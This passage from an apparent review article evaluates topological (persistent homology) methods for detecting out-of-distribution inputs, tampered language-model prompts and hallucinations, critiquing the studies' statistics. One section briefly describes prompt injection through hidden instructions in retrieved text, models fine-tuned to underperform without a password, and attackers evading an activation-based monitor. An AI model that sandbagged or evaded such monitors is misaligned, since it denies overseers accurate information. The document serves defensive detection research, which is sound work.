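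Beshkov (2026), in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, disputes how fast this happens. Persistent homology counts two parts of a class as joined if they come close enough, even if the network never maps them to the same point. Beshkov instead worked out which points the network merges, and on smaller versions of the same three datasets the Betti numbers fell much more gradually. This method can miss mergers in regions where the dataset has no points. Still, the earlier results probably describe distances at least as much as topology. They could still help detect failures, since a detector can use distances too.

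Simple classes can also be hard to separate. Two interlocked rings are each a single loop, but no plane can divide them. In *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, Ren and Lim (2026) reduced CIFAR-10 images to three dimensions and searched all 45 pairs of classes for such links. Classifiers tended to confuse the more consistently linked pairs more often, with a correlation of about 0.48. They stress that this is only a correlation.

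This result is one of the few in this area that concern actual errors, but it ranks pairs of classes and doesn't identify individual images. For birds and deer, a ReLU classifier was 90.6% accurate both on the 31 test images nearest to a detected link and on the 809 farthest from it.

### Longer bars for unfamiliar images

In *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, Datta, Hennig and colleagues (2025) tested whether simplification also happens in a realistic network and whether it breaks down on unfamiliar images. They trained ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and used the 512 activations of its second-to-last layer as coordinates. The unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They also trained a ResNet18 on MNIST digits and tested it on characters from EMNIST, a larger handwriting collection.

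For each source, they drew 150 images at random, computed the barcode and recorded the mean H0 lifetime. They repeated this 50,000 times.

| Source of the batch | CIFAR-10 classifier: 95% interval of the mean H0 lifetime | MNIST classifier: 95% interval of the mean H0 lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 1.452–1.586 | 1.000–1.118 |
| Test images | 1.529–1.719 | 0.996–1.113 |
| Unfamiliar images | 2.272–2.460 | 1.303–1.460 |

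These intervals appear to give the spread of results across batches, so drawing larger batches would narrow them but drawing more batches wouldn't. The centres are 1.62 for CIFAR-10 test images and 2.37 for CIFAR-100, about 15 standard deviations apart. A monitor would almost never misclassify a batch made up entirely of CIFAR-100 images as CIFAR-10.

Other parts of the barcode helped less. The longest H0 bar varied so much in length that the ranges overlapped, and for the MNIST classifier it was typically longer in training batches than in unfamiliar ones. The H1 lifetimes were short and overlapped for all three sources. Datta and colleagues point out that batches of 150 may be too small to reveal loops.

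They see it as an advantage that H0 is enough, since it takes the least computation. Relying on H0 alone also means that the result is about ordinary distances, because it shows that CIFAR-100 images lie farther from their neighbours in the minimum spanning tree than CIFAR-10 images do.

### Does a longer mean lifetime show a failure to simplify?

Datta and colleagues conclude that the network can't simplify unfamiliar images as it does familiar ones. The mean lifetime is a poor test of this, because a batch of 150 distinct points always has 149 finite H0 bars, and their mean depends on scale. If the network placed the unfamiliar images in the same arrangement as the familiar ones but 46% larger, the mean would rise from 1.62 to 2.37 without a change in topology. Naitzat and colleagues avoided this problem by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and measuring the distance between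 points as the number of links, which stretching doesn't change.

The number of classes also affects the mean lifetime. Suppose the network simplified both datasets perfectly, gathering each class into its own tight cluster. A random batch of 150 CIFAR-100 images would contain about 78 of the 100 classes, so it would have about 77 long bars between clusters, compared with nine for a CIFAR-10 batch. The mean lifetime would be much higher for CIFAR-100 despite the equal simplification. Drawing the unfamiliar images from only ten CIFAR-100 classes would have removed this difference.

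The reasoning from "familiar data are simplified" to "unsimplified data are unfamiliar" also has a gap. Datta and colleagues call the second statement the contrapositive of the first, and it would follow if the first held for every batch of familiar images. But the first is about whole classes, and part of a simple shape need not be simple. For example, a disk has no hole, but points chosen along a circle inside it form a loop. A batch of familiar images that covers only part of a class could therefore look complicated. And if a batch does contain unfamiliar images, there could be anywhere from one to all 150 of them.

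A detector also depends on a third claim, that unfamiliar data remain unsimplified, which doesn't follow from the other two. For example, a broken camera that sends 150 nearly identical grey frames would produce one tight cluster with very short bars. The dogs from an earlier section, whose activations overlapped heavily with the cats', might not lengthen the bars much either.

Datta and colleagues also don't compare batches of correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images with batches of misclassified ones, which would show directly whether the mean lifetime changes when the model makes errors. The mean lifetime is slightly higher and more variable for test images than for training images. Misclassified images might partly explain this, but so could other differences between the two sets.

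### Tampered prompts in six language models

*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) applies barcodes to six language models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt in the main dataset pairs a user's request with retrieved text. In the tampered prompts, that text contains a hidden instruction meant to make the model do something else. Each prompt becomes one point, whose coordinates are the activations for its last token in a given layer.

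For each layer they studied, they drew 64 subsamples of 4,096 clean prompts and 64 subsamples of 4,096 tampered ones. They computed the H0 and H1 barcodes of each subsample and reduced them to 41 statistics:

- seven summary values (such as the mean, median and maximum) for each of five quantities: the distances at which H0 bars end, the distances at which H1 bars begin and end, the H1 lifetimes, and the ratio of an H1 bar's beginning to its end;
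- the number of bars, their total length and their entropy, separately for H0 and H1. The entropy is highest when all bars are equally long.

They then dropped statistics strongly correlated with others, which left four to nine per layer for Mistral 7B. A logistic regression trained on 70% of the subsamples classified all of the other 30% correctly, in every layer tested and for all six models.

Tampered subsamples had a higher mean H0 lifetime and usually fewer but longer-lasting loops. The H0 difference held for every model, but the difference in loop count reversed in the last layer of the smallest model and had no clear direction in the largest.

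Fay and colleagues call this pattern topological compression and describe the tampered activations as structurally simpler. Datta and colleagues interpret the same change in H0, longer bars on average, as a sign that the network had failed to simplify its inputs. The two studies emphasise different parts of the barcode, and a set of points can be more spread out while also having fewer loops. But the meaning of "simple" is evidently not fixed enough here for us to predict whether unusual inputs should look simpler or more complicated.

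A second experiment used two models that the researchers had fine-tuned to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. In the barcodes for LLaMA3 8B, loops formed at larger distances when the model was underperforming than when the password unlocked it, as they mostly did for tampered prompts. In Mistral 7B, the same was true in the early layers, but the difference reversed from the middle of the network onward.

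### How batches turn a weak score into a perfect one

For comparison, Fay and colleagues trained several linear classifiers on single activations from Mistral 7B. Linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the direction that best separates two groups relative to their spread, was 99.5% accurate in the first layer and 100% accurate in the other four. Logistic regression was 87% accurate in the first layer and 99.5–100% accurate in the later ones. The barcodes' 100% accuracy looks slightly better, and Fay and colleagues describe it that way.

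However, the linear classifiers used one prompt at a time, while each barcode used 4,096. Suppose a score averages only 0.1 standard deviations higher for tampered prompts than for clean ones. Its AUROC on single prompts is about 0.53, barely better than guessing. Averaging the score over n independent prompts leaves the difference unchanged but divides the standard deviation by √n. With 4,096 prompts, √n is 64, so the difference is 6.4 standard deviations of the averaged score.

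| Prompts in a batch | Difference between clean and tampered, in standard deviations | AUROC | Accuracy with the threshold halfway between the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 52% |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 60% |
| 150 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 73% |
| 4,096 | 6.4 | above 0.9999 | 99.9% |

With 64 subsamples per condition, about 38 are left for testing. The score in the last row would classify all 38 correctly 97% of the time, even though it is almost useless on a single prompt.

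Smaller batches don't fully resolve this. In the later layers of Mistral 7B, Fay and colleagues also got perfect results with just 30 subsamples per condition, each of 100 prompts. By the same arithmetic, a score with an AUROC of about 0.63 on single prompts would have an even chance of classifying all 60 subsamples correctly.

The calculation also works in reverse for the images. A difference of 15 standard deviations between batches of 150 corresponds to about 1.25 standard deviations between single images, or an AUROC of 0.81. This is only a rough guide, because the bars in a barcode depend on one another and an H0 bar isn't the score of a particular image. But it suggests that single images give a useful signal, though one far from the near-certainty of the batch results.

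Linear discriminant analysis detects nearly all of the individual tampered prompts in Fay's data. A monitor that counted the flagged prompts in each batch would therefore separate the batches perfectly too. Fay and colleagues say that they mainly want to explain how clean and tampered activations differ, and that the barcodes complement linear methods. This is a better case for their approach than the comparison of accuracies.

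The researchers also computed barcodes for individual prompts. Here each point is a neuron, and its two coordinates are its activations in two consecutive layers. The total length of the loops differed between clean and tampered prompts. This difference disappeared when the researchers shuffled the neurons, so it depends on how activations pass from one layer to the next. The method could in principle yield a score for each prompt. But the researchers compared averages over 1,000 clean and 1,000 tampered prompts, and with groups that large, even a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would usually be statistically significant.

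### The same prompts in training and test batches

Another weakness of the perfect accuracy is that the training and test sets can share prompts. Fay and colleagues split the subsamples, not the prompts, into the two sets. The dataset contains just over 62,000 prompts, clean and tampered together, but 64 subsamples of 4,096 require 262,144 draws per condition, so many prompts must appear in several subsamples.

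About 45 of the 64 subsamples in each condition went into training. If half the prompts are clean and the subsamples are random, a prompt in a test subsample has a 99.8% chance of also being in at least one training subsample. Even if nearly all 62,000 prompts belonged to one condition, the chance for that condition would be about 95%. So the test subsamples are mostly new combinations of prompts already in the training subsamples.

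All the clean subsamples come from one collection of prompts and all the tampered ones from another. Any consistent difference between the two collections, such as the length or subject of the texts, would show up in every subsample, whether or not the tampering caused it. The logistic regression can't have memorised individual prompts from a handful of statistics, but it could be using such a difference. The test shows that the regression can separate these two collections, but it is much weaker evidence of how the regression would perform on new prompts.

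Two other results make it less likely that the pattern is an accident of the data. Fay and colleagues found the same pattern in a separate dataset, in which some attackers had tried to evade a defence based on activations. They also split the clean prompts into two random groups and found almost no difference in a related measure of local spread. This control rules out sampling noise, but not a difference in subject matter. A stricter test would divide the prompts before drawing any subsamples, ideally so that the test set contained different tasks and kinds of hidden instruction.

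### Barcodes of a model during fine-tuning

A June 2026 study that shares an author with Fay's handles the overlap more carefully. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) drew 64 subsamples of 160 activations from each set of 250, so two subsamples share about 102 points on average. They warn that treating the subsamples as independent observations leads to "highly inflated significance levels", so they average the 64 results and treat each set of activations as a single observation.

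In one experiment, researchers kept the prompts fixed while fine-tuning four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters to be helpful, harmless or both. They computed barcodes at regular points during training and compared them using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much the bars of one barcode must change to match those of another. The H1 barcodes changed most near the beginning of training. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and training goal, the change was more concentrated in the first third of training than expected if the checkpoints were in random order.

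These changes predicted the models' behaviour poorly. Three of the four models refused only about 2–3% of harmful prompts throughout, even as their activations reorganised. The fourth, which had already been trained to follow instructions, ended up refusing 8–40%, depending on the training goal. A finer measure, the change in next-token probabilities, peaked at the same checkpoint as the barcodes or one checkpoint later. Since the checkpoints were five training steps apart, the barcodes gave very little warning.

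For comparison, Malhotra and colleagues also tracked three simple statistics of the same activations, which the other two studies did not do. These were the position of the centre, the total variance and the mean distance between pairs. All three detected the early burst of change but soon returned to their usual levels, while the H1 barcodes kept changing.

This is the best evidence in these studies that loops capture information that simple distances miss, but it is unclear whether that information matters. A random, unstructured cloud of points, matched in size and dimension, had about 238 loops, so many of the loops in the real data may also be accidental. Small movements of many points could add up across hundreds of such loops and keep the measured change high.

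### Three unfamiliar images in a batch of 150

A batch score works best when most of the batch has changed. Suppose three of 150 images come from CIFAR-100 and the rest from the CIFAR-10 test set. If the mean lifetime rises in proportion to the share of unfamiliar images, it increases by 3/150 × 0.74, or about 0.015. The 95% interval for ordinary test batches is 0.19 wide, so this increase is too small to distinguish from the normal variation between batches.

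The next table assumes that a monitor raises an alarm when the mean lifetime exceeds 1.719, the top of that interval, and that results vary between batches as they do for ordinary test images.

| Unfamiliar images among 150 | Increase in the mean lifetime | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 0.015 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 17% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 53% |
| 38 | 0.19 | 97% |

The true figures could be better or worse. A lone unfamiliar image has few others like it nearby, so it may add a longer bar than it would in a batch full of unfamiliar images. If it falls inside a cluster of familiar images, it may instead lower the mean bar length.

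The mean lifetime is therefore unsuitable for stopping one tampered prompt among thousands, but an operator could use it to detect a change in the incoming data as a whole, such as after a hospital replaces its scanner or an app launches in a new country. In these cases, the operator could wait for a full batch, and would want to know about the change even if no single input looked strange. An alarm would be a reason to label a sample of the new data and measure the model's accuracy on it.

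Simpler scores could also work. The average confidence over a batch, or the average distance to the nearest training activation, also becomes more reliable as the batch grows. Neither Datta and colleagues nor Fay and colleagues compare their barcodes with such averages over the same batches, so it is unclear whether an operator would gain anything by computing a barcode.

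## Topological uncertainty: scoring single inputs by the network's active connections

The barcodes in the previous section mostly describe batches. A barcode can also describe a single input if its points are neurons and the input determines how strongly they are connected. In *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology* (2017), Gebhart and Schrater used this idea to detect tampered images. In *Topological Uncertainty* (2021), Lacombe, Ike and colleagues turned it into a score for how far to trust one prediction.

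### From activations to a spanning tree

Suppose neuron i has activation x(i) and feeds neuron j in the next layer with weight W(j,i). The activation graph of these two layers has a node for every neuron, and the edge from i to j has strength |W(j,i)x(i)|. An edge is strong if the input activates neuron i and the connection has a large weight. The absolute value removes the sign, so the edge strength doesn't show whether the connection raises or lowers the output of neuron j.

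For example, neurons A and B have activations 2 and 1, and both feed neurons C and D. The weights from A are 1 and −1.5, and those from B are 1 and 0.4, so the four edges have strengths 2, 3, 1 and 0.4. Persistent homology adds them from strongest to weakest:

- At 3, the edge A–D joins two neurons.
- At 2, the edge A–C adds a third.
- At 1, the edge B–C adds the last one, and all four neurons are connected.
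- At 0.4, the edge B–D only closes a loop, so it isn't needed.

The edges that joined separate components form the maximum spanning tree, with strengths 3, 2 and 1. Ballester and colleagues note that these edges correspond to the finite H0 bars, just as the edges of the minimum spanning tree do for points. All the bars start at the same value, so the list 3, 2, 1 describes the whole H0 diagram.

Two layers with n and m neurons always give n + m − 1 numbers, which makes diagrams easy to average and compare. Lacombe and colleagues sort both lists and compute

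Dist = √[(1/N) Σ (w_k − v_k)²],

where w_k and v_k are the k-th largest values in the two lists and N is their length. If the average list for some class is 3.5, 2 and 0.5, the input above lies at a distance of √(0.5/3), or about 0.41.

The topological uncertainty (TU) of an input is this distance averaged over the layers. Each distance is between the input's diagram and the average diagram of the training inputs for which the network predicted the same class. A high TU means that the input activates the network in an unusual way for that predicted class, even if the network is confident.

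The score is less topological than its name suggests, because the diagram largely records how strong the strongest connections are and how many neurons have zero activation. Every neuron's strongest edge belongs to the tree, and these edges always make up more than half of it. In the example they make up the whole tree, since 3 is the strongest edge of both A and D, 2 is the strongest edge of C, and 1 is the strongest edge of B. Each neuron with zero activation contributes a zero to the diagram.

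### Molecules and small photographs

Lacombe and colleagues tested TU on two small collections of molecules, MUTAG (188) and COX2 (467). They described each molecule by 40 numbers and trained networks with one hidden layer of 32 neurons. For each network, the OOD inputs were the other collection and 100 random graphs. They also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, using a design from a TensorFlow tutorial, and tested it on inputs from six other sources.

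The last two columns give the false-positive rate when the detector catches 95% of the cases it should catch.

| Training data | OOD data | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, TU | False positives, confidence | False positives, TU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | Random graphs | 0.017 | 0.998 | 98.4% | 0.0% |
| MUTAG | COX2 | 0.31 | 1.000 | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| COX2 | Random graphs | 0.014 | 0.999 | 91.2% | 0.0% |
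| COX2 | MUTAG | 0.011 | 1.000 | 91.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.549 | 0.864 | 93.6% | 65.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST (digits) | 0.583 | 0.947 | 94.7% | 25.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 0.276 | 0.658 | 90.6% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | DTD (textures) | 0.326 | 0.573 | 90.9% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise | 0.318 | 0.802 | 91.5% | 59.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.272 | 0.882 | 91.0% | 18.8% |

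TU beats the confidence baseline in every row, but in some rows the baseline ranks inputs backwards. Its AUROC of 0.017 means that the network was almost always more confident about random graphs than about real molecules, so reversing the score would have given 0.983. On the house numbers and textures, reversed confidence would have beaten TU, with 0.72 and 0.67 against 0.66 and 0.57. An operator couldn't have known in advance to reverse the score, so TU does have a practical advantage here. But confidence is usually higher on familiar inputs, as it was in Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, so these results are weak evidence of how much TU would improve on a baseline that ranks inputs correctly.

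The random graphs may also have been too easy. Lacombe and colleagues meant them to have as many edges on average (m) as the molecules, but they connected each pair of n nodes with probability m/n², which yields only about m/2 edges. A typical MUTAG molecule has 18 nodes and 20 edges, while its random counterpart would have about nine edges and fall into many pieces.

Another result can't be right as printed. For a digit classifier tested on pictures of clothing, the paper reports that scoring inputs by confidence gives a false-positive rate of 0% at 95% detection and an AUROC of 0.64. But a detector that catches 95% of the bad cases with no false alarms has an AUROC of at least 0.95. TU's numbers for this test, 5% and 0.98, are consistent with each other.

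Two other experiments come closer to measuring failure, although both average TU over many inputs. In the first, Lacombe and colleagues trained 45 networks, each to tell two MNIST digits apart, and tested all of them on 200 images of some pair of digits. The five networks with the lowest average TU were 14.8 percentage points more accurate on these images than the five with the highest. Selecting networks by confidence instead gave a gap of 6.6 points. A perfect selection method would have given a gap of about 50 points, so TU helps but leaves most of the difference unexplained.

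In the second experiment, they inverted up to 500 of the 784 pixels in 1,000 test digits. Accuracy fell and TU rose, while confidence stayed near 1. When they blurred the digits instead, confidence fell along with accuracy, so TU wasn't needed to notice the problem.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers now study larger networks and usually compare new OOD detectors with distance-based ones, such as Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores. Several of TU's inventors also soon stopped using the spanning tree.

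### Comparing the connections themselves

Sorting the strengths discards the information about which neurons they belong to. If all four weights in a small layer equal 1, the activations (2, 1) and (1, 2) both give a tree with strengths 2, 2 and 1. The distance between the two trees is zero, even though the larger activation is on a different neuron in each case.

*MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2023) keeps this information. Four of the researchers had also worked on TU. Their method stores the full table of values W(j,i)x(i), including signs, and measures its distance from the average table of each class. For the two inputs above, the tables differ by 1 in all four places, so the distance between them is 2. The researchers also tried replacing this distance with TU, but early results suggested no improvement despite the added complexity.

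The MAGDiff distance turns out to need no graph at all. The weights are the same for every input, so the squared distance from a class average simplifies to

Σ s(i) (x(i) − m(i))²,

where m(i) is the class's average activation for neuron i and s(i) is the sum of its squared outgoing weights. In the layer with neurons A and B, s is 3.25 for A and 1.16 for B. MAGDiff is therefore an ordinary distance between activations, in which neurons with large outgoing weights count for more.

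Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, kept the spanning tree but changed the graph. They first examined neural persistence, an older measure that builds the same kind of tree from a network's weights alone. Shuffling the weights within the later layers of trained networks barely changed this measure. In those layers, it mostly reflected the variance of the weights, which is much easier to compute. This result doesn't refute TU, which also uses activations, but it is a reason to check what the tree contributes.

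Their alternative, deep graph persistence (DGP), uses paths through the whole network. It defines a path's strength as the strength of its weakest edge. DGP finds the strongest path between each input neuron and each output neuron, then builds a single spanning tree from the strengths of these paths. It also standardises the edge strengths in each layer, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, so that one layer with large values doesn't dominate.

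Girrbach and colleagues compared four methods on images with added noise, blur or blackened pixels. They ran the same statistical test on each method's output for a batch and counted how often the test flagged the batch as different from clean images. For TU, they used the distances to all class averages, which worked better than the original score. The table shows their results for batches of 100 images, averaged over four corruptions.

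| Method | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs | 18% | 29% | 47% |
| TU | 27% | 19% | 33% |
| MAGDiff | 30% | 26% | 43% |
| DGP | 42% | 33% | 56% |

TU did better than the plain softmax outputs on CIFAR-10 and worse on the other two datasets. This comparison is less favorable to TU than the one from 2021, probably in part because the test can use changes in the outputs in any direction. DGP did best overall but was less successful with subtler changes such as rotation and zoom, which the table leaves out.

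Much of DGP's advantage may come from standardising the layers. On MNIST, standardisation raised TU's average from 33% to 52%, close to DGP's 56%. Using whole-network paths without standardisation gave 46%. Each change helps on its own, but once the layers are standardised, whole-network paths add only about three points.

### Sampling the weights of a Bayesian network

TU treats the network's weights as fixed. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over its weights, so one can draw several versions of the network and see whether they agree. Yeh and Yang (2025), in *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, apply this to activation graphs. Their predictive topological uncertainty (pTU) is

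pTU(x) = (1/L) Σ Var[D_ℓ(x)],

where D_ℓ(x) is the diagram of layer ℓ, L is the number of layers, and the variance is over the sampled weights. If one version of the network gives the strengths 3, 2, 1 and another gives 4, 2, 0, their average is 3.5, 2, 0.5. Each list has a squared distance of 0.5 from it, so the layer's variance is 0.5. pTU thus measures disagreement between versions of the network. An input that produces the same odd diagram in every version gets a low value.

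Each input has its own pTU, but Yeh and Yang use these values to test whole datasets for shift. They compute pTU for familiar and new images and measure the distance between the two distributions. They then shuffle the images between the groups many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a distance at least as large as the original.

The experiments used small networks trained on images of house numbers, digits and clothing, all reduced to 28 × 28 greyscale pixels, with 30 weight samples per image.

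| Trained on | House numbers | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.976 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.026 |
| Digits | 0.001 | 0.946 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Clothing | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.053 | 0.001 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, the test flags all nine unfamiliar datasets and none of the familiar ones, though it comes close to flagging clothing when tested against itself. Yeh and Yang write that the house-number network missed CIFAR-10, which they attribute to the network's accuracy of only 70%, but their own table shows that the test flagged it. They don't compare pTU with the original TU or with confidence. Digits and photographs differ so much that many simpler statistics would probably separate them too.

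To measure the test's power, they added noise to the clothing images and raised its mean from 0 to 0.5, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Over 100 repetitions at each level, the test rejected more often as the shift grew. They then repeated the experiment with networks trained on noisy images and concluded that mild training noise makes a network more robust, while strong noise may do the opposite. However, a low rejection rate could mean either that the network is robust to the shift or that the test fails to detect it, and only the accuracy on the shifted images can distinguish the two.

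The abstract describes pTU as insensitive to the network's architecture, but in the relevant experiment, the distribution of pTU widened as the researchers added layers without changing the total number of neurons. This doesn't invalidate the test, which compares two datasets in one network, but a pTU value from one architecture can't serve as a threshold for another.

### Failed inferences about neutron stars

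The most direct evidence on failures comes from astrophysics. The equation of state of a neutron star describes how its pressure depends on its density, and physicists try to infer it from the masses and radii of observed stars. In *Topological Uncertainty for Anomaly Detection in the Neural-network EoS Inference*, Fukushima and Kamata (2025) trained networks on simulated stars to make this inference. Each network takes the masses and radii of 20 stars and outputs five numbers that determine the pressure at different densities.

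They counted an inference as failed if the logarithm of the pressure was off by more than a chosen tolerance at any of the three lowest density points. They then computed one average diagram for successful training cases and another for failed ones. A new input is predicted to fail if its diagram is closer to the average for failed cases. Unlike the original, this version of TU needs examples of known failures.

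Fukushima and Kamata tested the method on 500 new successes and 500 new failures for each setting. In the best case, it classified more than 90% correctly. For most network designs, it caught nearly all the failures once the tolerance was about 0.3 or higher, and most of its mistakes were false alarms. But it caught failures poorly on one network with four hidden layers of equal size, and did worse there than on a smaller network with two. The researchers couldn't explain why, so a user would have to check the method separately for each network.

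The equal numbers of successes and failures also make the result look better than it would in use. For most tolerances, about 10–20% of inferences in the training data failed. If one inference in ten fails and the method is right 90% of the time on both failures and successes, 1,000 inferences produce 90 true alarms and 90 false ones.

The study doesn't compare TU with any other method. One baseline could be an ordinary classifier trained on the activations with the same labels. Another could be a physical check, since masses and radii are easy to compute from an equation of state. One could compute the stars that an inferred equation of state implies and see whether they match the 20 in the input. Some wrong answers might pass this check, but comparing TU with it would show how much TU adds to what a physicist can already verify.

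### Misclassified images, skip connections and transformers

For image classifiers, neither Lacombe and colleagues nor Yeh and Yang test whether their scores are higher for misclassified familiar images than for correctly classified ones. TU may miss some of these errors because it compares an input with others that received the same prediction, so a dog that the network processes just like a cat will get a low score. Rair and colleagues found this kind of overlap in offensive tweets. The neutron-star result doesn't establish whether these scores would detect such errors in classifiers, because that method learned from labelled failures.

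The networks were also small, or only some of their layers were used. For digits, Lacombe and colleagues computed TU on just the last two layers. Arnal and colleagues tested MAGDiff on ResNet18, but only on its final layer. The original aim was to look at the whole network instead of its output, but these experiments give little evidence about the inside of a deep network.

A graph of two neighbouring layers leaves out skip connections, which carry a layer's input past one or more layers and add it back in later. ResNets and the transformers behind current language models both use them. A graph of the whole network could include them, but it would be enormous. Even LeNet, a small early image classifier, has too many connections to analyse in full, so *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks* (2022) reduces the graph to "under-optimized" edges, which an attacker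 might exploit.

Transformers add another difficulty because no fixed weight W(j,i) describes the connections their attention heads make between tokens. How much each token draws on every other token changes with the input. The closest study, *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformers' Predictions via Topological Analysis of the Attention Matrices* (2023), uses a different graph for this or a similar reason. Its nodes are tokens and its edges are the attention between them. The method uses the barcodes of single heads and pairs of heads in BERT to learn to estimate how much confidence a prediction deserves. Like TU, it scores single inputs, but it does not test whether activation graphs would work in a transformer.

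## Detecting hallucinated answers from topology inside the model

A hallucination is a fluent answer that is false or unsupported by the model's source material. Detecting hallucinations is the most direct test of failure prediction in language models, because the detector must score each answer before anyone has checked it. Some detectors build graphs in which attention connects the tokens, as the BERT study did. Others use each token's activations, often called hidden states.

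Every result depends on how the researchers labeled answers as hallucinated. Human annotators marked the errors in FAVA, a set of encyclopedia-style passages, and in RAGTruth, which includes summaries of supplied texts. For short questions, researchers usually have another language model or a similarity formula compare the answer with a reference, and for code they run tests.

When annotators mark individual errors, researchers often label a whole text as hallucinated if it contains at least one, so longer texts are more likely to get that label. If every sentence had a 10% chance of containing an error, 27% of three-sentence texts and 65% of ten-sentence texts would be labeled hallucinated. A detector that only counted words would then beat chance. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that hallucinated responses tend to be longer, and that length alone often matches or beats more sophisticated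 detectors.

### HalluZig: loops that form and break between layers

In each layer of a language model, every token draws information from itself and from earlier tokens, with attention weights that add up to 1. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. *HalluZig* (Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey, 2026) looks for hallucinations in how these weights change from layer to layer. It does this in five steps.

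1. Run the text through a model and average the attention weights over all heads in each layer.
2. For each layer, draw a graph with the tokens as nodes and the strongest 10% of the weights as edges.
3. Between each pair of neighbouring layers, insert a graph that contains the edges of both.
4. Record where loops appear and disappear along this sequence, and drop bars shorter than five layers.
5. Convert the barcode into a list of numbers and train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to recognise hallucinated texts.

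Ordinary persistent homology can't handle step 4, because it only ever adds edges. Zigzag persistence also allows edges to disappear. Moving from a layer to the combined graph adds edges, and moving from there to the next layer removes some. In this example with four tokens, one loop replaces another:

| Graph | Edges | Independent loops |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | AB, BC, CA | ABC |
| Layers 1 and 2 combined | AB, BC, CA, CD | ABC |
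| Layer 2 | AB, BC, CA, CD | ABC |
| Layers 2 and 3 combined | AB, BC, CA, CD, DA | ABC, ABCD |
| Layer 3 | AB, BC, CD, DA | ABCD |

The bar for ABC runs from layer 1 to the last combined graph and ends when the edge CA disappears. The bar for ABCD begins in that combined graph. Unlike in the Vietoris–Rips complex, triangles are not filled in here, so three tokens that are all connected to each other count as a loop.

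Samaga and colleagues tried three ways to carry out step 5, and persistence images usually worked best. A persistence image plots each bar as a dot and blurs the dots into a 32 × 32 grid. A Betti curve counts the active bars at 32 points along the sequence. Persistence entropy, which Fay and colleagues also used, is a single number.

The researchers expected factual texts to have stable loops and hallucinated texts to have many short-lived ones. But step 4 drops the short bars, which removes many of the short-lived loops they expected in hallucinated texts.

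The table shows AUROCs for persistence images and for the best earlier attention-based method in each comparison.

| Dataset | Model | Earlier method | HalluZig, best run | HalluZig, mean of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA | Llama-2-7B | 0.723 | 0.821 | 0.787 |
| FAVA | Llama-3-8B | 0.682 | 0.826 | 0.789 |
| FAVA | Vicuna-7B | 0.717 | 0.833 | 0.792 |
| RAGTruth summaries | Llama-2-7B | 0.542 | 0.734 | – |
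| NQ-Open | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.748 | 0.730 | 0.683 |
| NQ-Open | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.694 | 0.712 | 0.673 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.589 | 0.733 | 0.659 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.581 | 0.641 | 0.621 |

The paper's main text reports only the best runs, so an operator should expect worse results. The five-run means are a fairer guide, and on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, they fall below the earlier method's results for both models. On FAVA and RAGTruth, the earlier method is the attention score from LLM-Check, a detector that doesn't train on labels. HalluZig needs labelled hallucinations and trained on 80% of the FAVA data, which may explain part of its lead on that dataset.

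The question-answering labels are also somewhat unreliable. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, assigned them by comparing each answer with one reference. Its instructions defined a hallucination as an answer with facts that the reference lacks, so a correct answer with an extra detail could be labeled a hallucination. On what appears to be TruthfulQA, it gave one label to 711 answers and the other to only 91. A test set with one fifth of these answers would contain about 18 from the smaller class, which helps explain why the AUROC varied by several points between runs.

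Samaga and colleagues also replaced zigzag persistence with a separate barcode for each layer, and performance dropped clearly. This suggests that tracking loops between layers improves detection over ordinary persistent homology. They don't compare HalluZig with a classifier trained on the hidden states, so it's unclear whether the loops add any information beyond what the hidden states provide.

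### How much length could explain

Keeping a fixed share of the attention weights makes the number of loops depend heavily on the length of the text. The number of independent loops in a graph equals its edges minus its nodes plus its separate pieces. A text of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs of tokens. If the 10% cutoff applies to these pairs, the graph has 495 edges and between 396 and 464 loops, however the attention is arranged. With the same cutoff, a text of 200 tokens has 1,990 edges and between 1,791 and 1,927 loops.

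The arrangement still affects how long each loop lasts, and HalluZig leaves out the shortest bars. But longer texts should generally have more bars, and persistence images and Betti curves both reflect the number of bars, so the random forest may partly be measuring text length. Samaga and colleagues report no control for text length.

Two of their other results fit this explanation. A classifier trained on Vicuna's attention and tested on Llama-3's beat LLM-Check's score by 3%, and the reverse transfer beat it by 7%. The researchers conclude that different models may hallucinate in similar ways. But the passages for both models came from the same dataset, and a passage that is long for one model is long for the other. On the RAGTruth summaries, the method reached 0.745 with Mistral-7B in place of the model that wrote them, and 0.734 with the original model. The signal therefore seems to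 come at least partly from the text. The researchers didn't test transfer to a new dataset.

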